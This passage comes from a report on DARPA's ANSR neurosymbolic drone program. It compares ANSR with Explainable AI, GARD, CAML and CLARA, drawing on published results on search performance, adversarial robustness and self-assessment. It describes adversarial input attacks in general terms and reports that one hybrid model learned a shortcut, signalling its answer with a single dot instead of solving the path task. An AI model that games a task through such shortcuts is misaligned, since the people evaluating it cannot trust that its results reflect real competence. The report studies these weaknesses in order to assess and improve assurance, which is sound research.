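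*NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) describes the Monash team's entry. The team's drone had five minutes to find specific cars, such as a red SUV, in an area 500 meters square. A find counted if the drone reported the car within 5 meters of its true position. Neural networks detected and classified cars. A symbolic world model combined these sightings over time and threw out impossible ones, such as a car inside a wall. A planner used the probabilities to decide where to search and for how long.

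The system found 61.8 percent of the targets, compared with 29.6 percent for a baseline made of a standard detector and a standard route planner. Replacing only the planner raised the baseline to 31.7 percent, and replacing only the perception raised it to 36.2 percent. Replacing both raised it to 40.3 percent, and the world model added the rest. The parts evidently depend on one another, since the world model made almost no difference with the standard planner. This is probably because the team's planner let the drone see each car from more angles, which gave the world model more to combine.

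This is good evidence that explicit knowledge helps in a search, but the results fall well short of DARPA's ambitions. The share of targets missed fell by a little under half, compared with the nine tenths DARPA wanted, and about 40 percent of the cars in the system's final reports were still wrong. The baseline's planner was also symbolic, so the experiment did not compare a hybrid system with a purely neural one. And the world model began with an accurate map of walls, trees and roads, which a drone over an unfamiliar city might lack.

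The design is also less tightly integrated than the one in the solicitation. Perception feeds the world model, which feeds the planner, but the system does not repeatedly retrain its network and its rules against each other. Cai and colleagues tested it only in simulation and did not present an assurance case, so the result is evidence about whether hybrid systems perform better, but little if any evidence about whether they are easier to assure.

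### Whether rules make a network harder to fool

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, tested the robustness claim more directly. They worked at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, neither of which is on DARPA's list of ANSR teams. For each task they trained an ordinary neural network and a hybrid with the same neural core, in which a logic program written in a language called Scallop did the reasoning. They then made small changes to the inputs, calculated to cause mistakes, and measured how much of its accuracy each system lost:

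| Task | Neural network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three handwritten digits | 18% | 7% |
| Counting the 3s and 4s among five digits | 31% | 7–9% |
| Identifying leaves | 60% | 68–79% |
| Recognizing spoken words | 66% | 81–87% |
| Deciding whether a path connects two dots | 71% | 97–99% |

The hybrids did better where people already knew the exact rule. Addition works the same way for every input, so an attacker can corrupt the reading of a digit but not the addition itself. In the leaf and speech tasks, the rules used features that the network had to learn to recognize, such as a leaf's outline or the sounds in a word. The rules gave little protection there because the attack could change those features.

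On the path task, the hybrid was about as accurate as the network. But when Richards and colleagues plotted its symbols, they found that it had learned to signal its answer by switching a single dot on or off instead of tracing paths. An ordinary network could take a similar shortcut without anyone noticing, so being able to see it is an advantage of hybrid systems. But the rules did not prevent the shortcut, and the hybrid was easier to attack than the network.

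Under ordinary corruptions such as blur and fog, every hybrid with a reported figure lost more than 5 percent of its accuracy. These hybrids could still meet ANSR's target, because DARPA planned to change what was in a scene rather than the quality of the picture. But the losses suggest that adding logic to a network is not enough to make it robust.

A more recent test, closer to ANSR's kind of mission, gives a similarly modest result. *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) uses Scallop rules to choose landing sites for drones. It picked a safe touchdown point in 61 of 72 simulated scenes, compared with 57 for the next best method, but with so few scenes that difference could easily be chance. Another method proposed a site in only 63 scenes, and 53 of those sites were safe. Its 84 percent success rate on proposed sites was almost the same as the hybrid's 85 percent, and it typically left more room around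 obstacles than the hybrid did.

### The bet against scale

DARPA also based ANSR on the judgment, stated in its 2022 solicitation, that the trend toward models with hundreds of billions of parameters was unsustainable because of the computing power and data they needed. As a forecast, this has not held up. Companies kept scaling their models, which became far more capable, and the Pentagon became a customer. In June 2025, according to Forecast International, the Pentagon's AI office gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes of frontier AI, and equivalent contracts for Anthropic, Google and xAI followed in July. Each contract's ceiling is more than four times ANSR's listed budget for all four years.

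DARPA's narrower argument, about what the military can use, has held up better. DARPA argued that military applications are short of data and computing power and often cannot reach large data centers. A small drone that loses its connection still has to run its software on board. In a 2026 call for proposals, DARPA was still looking for "vastly more energy-efficient and assured" AI that runs on devices in the field.

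But these limits apply more to running a model than to training one. Once a company has paid to train a large model, a drone team can adapt it with little data of its own. The Monash team, for example, trained a simple classifier on top of CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images to text, to recognize the colors and types of cars. The team also used a large language model to write the code that directed the drone's perception, and stored that code for reuse on similar missions to save computing. SRI likewise combines large pretrained models with logic programming in its ANSR framework, TrinityNS.

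Hybrid methods were also meant to ease the shortage of data, and sometimes they do. With only 5 percent of the training data, Richards and colleagues' hybrid added three digits correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the network. With the same cut in data, the hybrid classified everyday photographs correctly 30 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the network. Reconnaissance is probably more like classifying photographs, since nobody can write down an exact rule for recognizing a threat.

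Using large pretrained models makes ANSR's assurance problem harder. CLIP is far larger than the networks for which Cofer thought engineers could make a convincing safety case, and every symbolic step in the Monash system depends on the output of such models.

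## How Explainable AI, GARD, Competency-Aware Machine Learning and CLARA compare with ANSR

In ANSR's solicitation, DARPA said that neural networks handle unfamiliar situations poorly, that how they reach their answers is opaque, and that small changes to an input can make them fail. By 2022 the agency had funded one program on opaque answers (Explainable AI), one on manipulated inputs (GARD) and one on systems that can't detect when conditions have made them unreliable (Competency-Aware Machine Learning, or CAML). The technical part of the solicitation names Assured Autonomy but none of these three, so unless another source shows more, they are linked to ANSR only by similar aims. CLARA came almost four years after ANSR's solicitation and shares ANSR's central idea.

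| Program | Failure it addresses | Mechanism | When it applies | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | Users can't tell why a model made a decision | Models and interfaces that produce explanations | Development, use and later review | Users understand the system, trust it appropriately and work better with it |
| GARD | Someone alters an input to mislead a model | Defenses for the model, and tools to test them | Mainly before deployment | The model withstands broad categories of attack |
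| CAML | A system doesn't know when it is likely to fail | A learned record of how conditions affect performance | Mission planning and operation | The system's statements about itself are accurate |
| CLARA | Nobody can verify or trace a learned system's answers | Automated reasoning inside the learning system | Training, and every answer in use | Every answer has a proof, with no more errors than the best existing system |
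| ANSR | Networks break down in new situations, and fallbacks interrupt the mission | Learning and symbolic reasoning that correct each other | Training and operation | Tenfold better performance, and under 5% loss when the scene changes |

### Explainable AI and the person reading the explanation

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) lists what a user should be able to say to a system, including "I know when to trust you". *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes the program's goal as appropriate trust, so a good explanation should sometimes make a person trust the system less.

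Some Explainable AI teams built models with a structure that people could follow, such as causal models. Others modified neural networks to learn more explainable features. A third approach treated the model as a black box, experimenting with it and fitting a simpler model that behaved in roughly the same way. An explanation taken from the simpler model can be wrong about the original. In an ANSR system, the rules help determine each decision, so an engineer who reads them learns something about its actual cause.

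*Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's slide presentation from July 2021, summarizes user studies with 12,700 participants, about 10,800 of whom worked without supervision, for example on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need the help, and the mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. The slides give no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how large the benefit was.

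In one study, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare gave radiologists examples chosen to teach them how an algorithm diagnosed collapsed lungs. The radiologists then predicted the algorithm's answer better than they predicted the condition itself. Being able to predict the algorithm's answer helps someone test it, but the study doesn't show that the explanations improved diagnosis. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked on the program, concluded that explanations need to be highly tailored to their scenario, which makes a general-purpose explainer less likely.

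Two other results came closer to ANSR's approach. In the first, Guided Zoom compared the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the network had used in training, and corrected some mistakes. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 percent on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft. These gains were small, but they came from using an explanation method to improve the model itself. In the second, people gave a self-driving car advice as written rules. According to Turek, this made the car safer and raised trust significantly more than explanations alone did. The rules supplied knowledge that the network had missed, and DARPA wanted symbolic knowledge to do the same in ANSR.

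In ANSR's solicitation, DARPA also asked for transparency, but expected it to come from assurance arguments and evidence, which engineers and evaluators read. Soldiers give feedback for the evaluation only in the live exercises of phase 3. The drone is also supposed to carry out its reconnaissance unaided, so for most of its decisions nobody would be able to read an explanation in time.

### GARD and inputs made to mislead

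When DARPA launched GARD, it gave the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, though a person would still have recognized it. Turek told CSIS that attackers can interfere with sensor data directly or place something in the physical world for a camera to pick up, and that both are separate from ordinary hacking.

Defenses existed in 2019, but each worked against particular attacks that its designers had chosen in advance. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defenses against broad categories of attack, and more realistic tests. The tests are probably GARD's most lasting product. DARPA (2021) released them to the public that December, and DARPA lists four sets of resources:

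- **Armory** is a testbed for running repeatable evaluations of defenses at scale.
- **Adversarial Robustness Toolbox** has tools for attacking and defending a developer's own models.
- **APRICOT** is a dataset for studying how well physical attacks on object detectors work in real surroundings.
- **Google's self-study repository** contains "test dummies", each built on a common idea for a defense, on which researchers can practice finding weaknesses.

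Bruce Draper, GARD's manager, compared this openness to cryptography's. He told MeriTalk that technology in that field improves if people are free to "take a run at things". The argument is reasonable because a defense tested only by its inventors may have faced only weak attacks.

The defenses themselves are harder to judge. Turek called them state of the art and said that the Pentagon's AI office could adapt the tools it had received for military use. Neither his account to CSIS nor DARPA's program page reports how much accuracy a defended model keeps under attack. "State of the art" may not mean much here, since DARPA itself described attacks as growing stronger against countermeasures while needing less knowledge of the target. DARPA had planned for GARD to wind down in fiscal 2024, according to budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop (2024).

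By 2022 DARPA was more pessimistic about neural networks on their own. ANSR's solicitation states that theoretical work had found that their weakness to adversarial inputs was fundamental. That was a reason to try a different kind of model, but the hybrids that Richards and colleagues tested were sometimes easier to attack than plain networks.

The two programs also test for different things. In GARD's basic case, the scene looks the same to a person, but the model's answer changes. ANSR's 5 percent target is about scenes that actually change, so a system could pass either test and fail the other. DARPA also asked ANSR's red team to develop ways of spoofing the learned components, including attacks on hybrid algorithms that other teams had yet to invent. This is the closest overlap between the programs. The description of the red team's work does not mention GARD's public tools, though they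 would be an obvious place to start.

### Systems that estimate their own competence

DARPA started Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) because autonomous systems could not warn operators when weather or lighting affected their performance. Operators would use the warnings to choose a machine for a mission and decide how much freedom to give it. The agency awarded contracts worth $20.9 million to SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. SRI later joined ANSR, but that doesn't show that any method carried over from CAML. DARPA's *CAML* now marks the program as complete.

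BAE Systems built its software, MindfuL, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In examples given by Defence Online, a system using it might report that it had navigated obstacles 1,000 times in sunny, dry conditions with over 99 percent accuracy. In rain, it might report only 100 attempts with 80 percent accuracy and recommend that a human take over. The number of attempts matters as much as the percentage, since after 80 successes in 100 independent runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 87 percent.

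Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, describe how BAE's method worked on a simulated self-driving car:

1. The team generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained a neural network on half of them to estimate the distance to obstacles. The car had to maneuver around anything within 8 meters.
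2. They measured the network's errors and grouped similar patterns of activity inside it into what they called strategies.
3. A statistical method for finding recurring themes in data then identified the combinations of conditions that affected the errors and strategies.
4. Further models learned to predict, from the conditions in a new image, how well the network would do and which strategy it would use.

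A network might usually use one strategy in the dark and another in sunshine. If it uses its sunshine strategy on a dark image, something has probably gone wrong, even if the distance it reports looks normal. The system can also compare its prediction with an operator's requirement, such as that the car detect 99 percent of obstacles in time to avoid them when it is sunny. If the network is likely to fall short, the system can suggest another course of action.

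In the program's second year, the system identified over 95 percent of the conditions that mattered and predicted the network's strategy correctly 90 percent of the time. Its performance estimates fell within the expected range 80 percent of the time when it summarized conditions in a few broad combinations, and 99 percent when it could use all the detail it had learned. An operator in a hurry would want the broad summary, which seems to be less accurate. Planer and Sierchio also measured the network's competence on its training images, where networks usually do better than on new ones.

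These figures describe the self-assessment, and that was deliberate. DARPA would judge the accuracy of what a machine reported about its competence, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*, and excluded the development of new machine learning platforms. A common measure, which BAE also used, is the Brier score:

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability of success on trial *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the system succeeded and 0 if it failed. A drone that predicts certain failure every time and then fails every time gets a perfect score of zero. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) makes the general point that a good score doesn't show whether the machine does the task well. More worryingly, it adds that a machine bases predictions of its own success largely on its own model of the task, which may be wrong.

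A runtime monitor like Vanderbilt's raises an alarm when an image looks unlike the training data, whereas CAML focuses on how conditions affect performance. A network may have seen thousands of night images and still perform poorly at night. The monitor would then raise no alarm, but a competency report would warn the operator. In entirely new conditions, the monitor is more useful, because a competency system has no record of performance in them. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) combined the two ideas for a robot on a simulated delivery. A quick statistical test compared the robot's observations with its model's predictions, and the robot reassessed its chances of success only when the test showed a need.

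Like CAML's competency reports, ANSR's "assured regions" show where a system can be trusted, but they rest on proof, whereas competency reports extrapolate from past trials. The programs are more alike outside those regions, where ANSR's teams can only estimate risk. CAML could tell an operator that a drone was unreliable in rain, but ANSR was also supposed to produce a drone that performed better in rain. DARPA wanted ANSR's assured region to cover as much of the expected mission as possible, and if it was too small, teams could change the specification or the system itself.

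### CLARA and proofs inside machine learning

By 2026, companies commonly connected language models to separate reasoning tools. DARPA considers this "tack-on" approach a limited safeguard because the learned model still controls the system, and the system as a whole has weak assurance. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) explains that in this approach, a model often sends requests to an outside system. CLARA's teams have to build reasoning into the "guts" of the model, so that both its training and its answers depend on logic. ANSR's solicitation had asked for deep integration four years earlier. The Monash team's ANSR drone would probably not meet CLARA's standard, because its networks pass their results to a separate world model.

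CLARA's proof requirement is stricter than anything in ANSR. CLARA software must automatically prove each answer and present the proof in layers that a person can open step by step, with each step expanding into no more than about ten others. It also may not make more errors than the best existing system. DARPA cites as a precedent a 2015 pilot in which software applied a US banking regulation about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual process, with about a hundredth of the false alarms. That software had the advantage of working from written rules, whereas a drone has to start from raw image data.

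DARPA had given the example of a rule against choosing a target too close to a school bus, and one bidder asked how likely it would have to be that terrorists were using a school before the system could make an exception. DARPA replied that systems should supply probabilities and information about them, such as upper and lower bounds. It did not name a threshold, so people would still have to choose one.

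Proofs can also take too long to compute. DARPA therefore requires in phase 1 that the time to compute answers grow no faster than a polynomial function of the input's size, and extends this limit to training in phase 2. DARPA gives the example of representing the probabilities of 600 true-or-false statements. In general, a system would need a number for every combination of true and false, or 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers, which is more than 10¹⁸⁰. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it needs only 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440.

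The saving depends on the groups being independent. When another bidder pointed out that this structure is often unknown, DARPA answered that learning it was one of the program's technical challenges and would not necessarily bring back the original problem. A polynomial limit also doesn't guarantee a fast answer. If computing time grows with the cube of the input, doubling the input makes the computation take eight times as long, which could be too slow for a drone approaching a wall. ANSR's solicitation sets no such limit, but it lists the timeliness of the drone's picture of the scene as something to measure, which is closer to what an operator needs.

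DARPA limits each CLARA team to $2 million over both phases, including any prize money from the program's two hackathons. SRI's share of ANSR is $5.4 million. CLARA teams produce a feasibility study and a proof of concept, with no live exercise. They also propose their own applications and benchmarks, whereas all ANSR teams work toward the same reconnaissance mission. This gives CLARA more variety, but its results will be harder to compare, and a team could choose a problem that suits its method. An independent evaluation group and the shared hackathon problems reduce that risk.

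CLARA, a related program from another DARPA office, looks like a continuation of ANSR in some respects. Teams in phase 2 must show that their systems need less training data than existing ones, an improvement DARPA also hoped to get from ANSR, and DARPA told a bidder that robots were a suitable application. But DARPA does not mention ANSR in its CLARA briefing, program page or answers to bidders. Asked about a link to a different program, CODORD, DARPA said that CODORD uses ErgoAI, a reasoning system that the CLARA solicitation also cites, and that neither program depends on the other. CLARA is too new to judge by its results.

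### One misidentified vehicle

A drone searching a town at dusk for a military truck might come across a school bus parked under some trees. Its neural network might assign an 80 percent probability that the object is the truck and a 20 percent probability that it is a bus.

An Explainable AI tool could highlight the part of the image that led to this answer. If that part was a patch of leaves resembling camouflage, an analyst who was watching and had time to look would have good reason to doubt the label. GARD's defenses would matter if somebody had marked the vehicle to mislead the network, but they were not designed for errors caused by ordinary dusk and leaves.

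CAML's technology could report that the network had done poorly on partly hidden vehicles in low light and recommend that a person check, but it wouldn't correct the label. A runtime monitor from Assured Autonomy might flag the image as unfamiliar and make the drone hold its position, which is safe but doesn't identify the vehicle either.

An ANSR system could use background knowledge about the town. Suppose it had earlier detected the vehicle stopping briefly at several houses, and its background knowledge included that buses do this ten times as often as military trucks. The network's odds of 4 to 1 in favor of a truck would fall to 4 to 10, or about a 29 percent chance that the vehicle is a truck. The drone could then fly around the trees for a better view. The system would gain much less without the earlier sighting or with a bad estimate of how buses behave.

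CLARA's methods could attach a proof to that conclusion, so an officer could trace the 29 percent back to the image, the stops and the assumed ten-to-one ratio. If the network had assigned zero probability to a bus, the same reasoning would have produced a valid proof that the vehicle was a truck.
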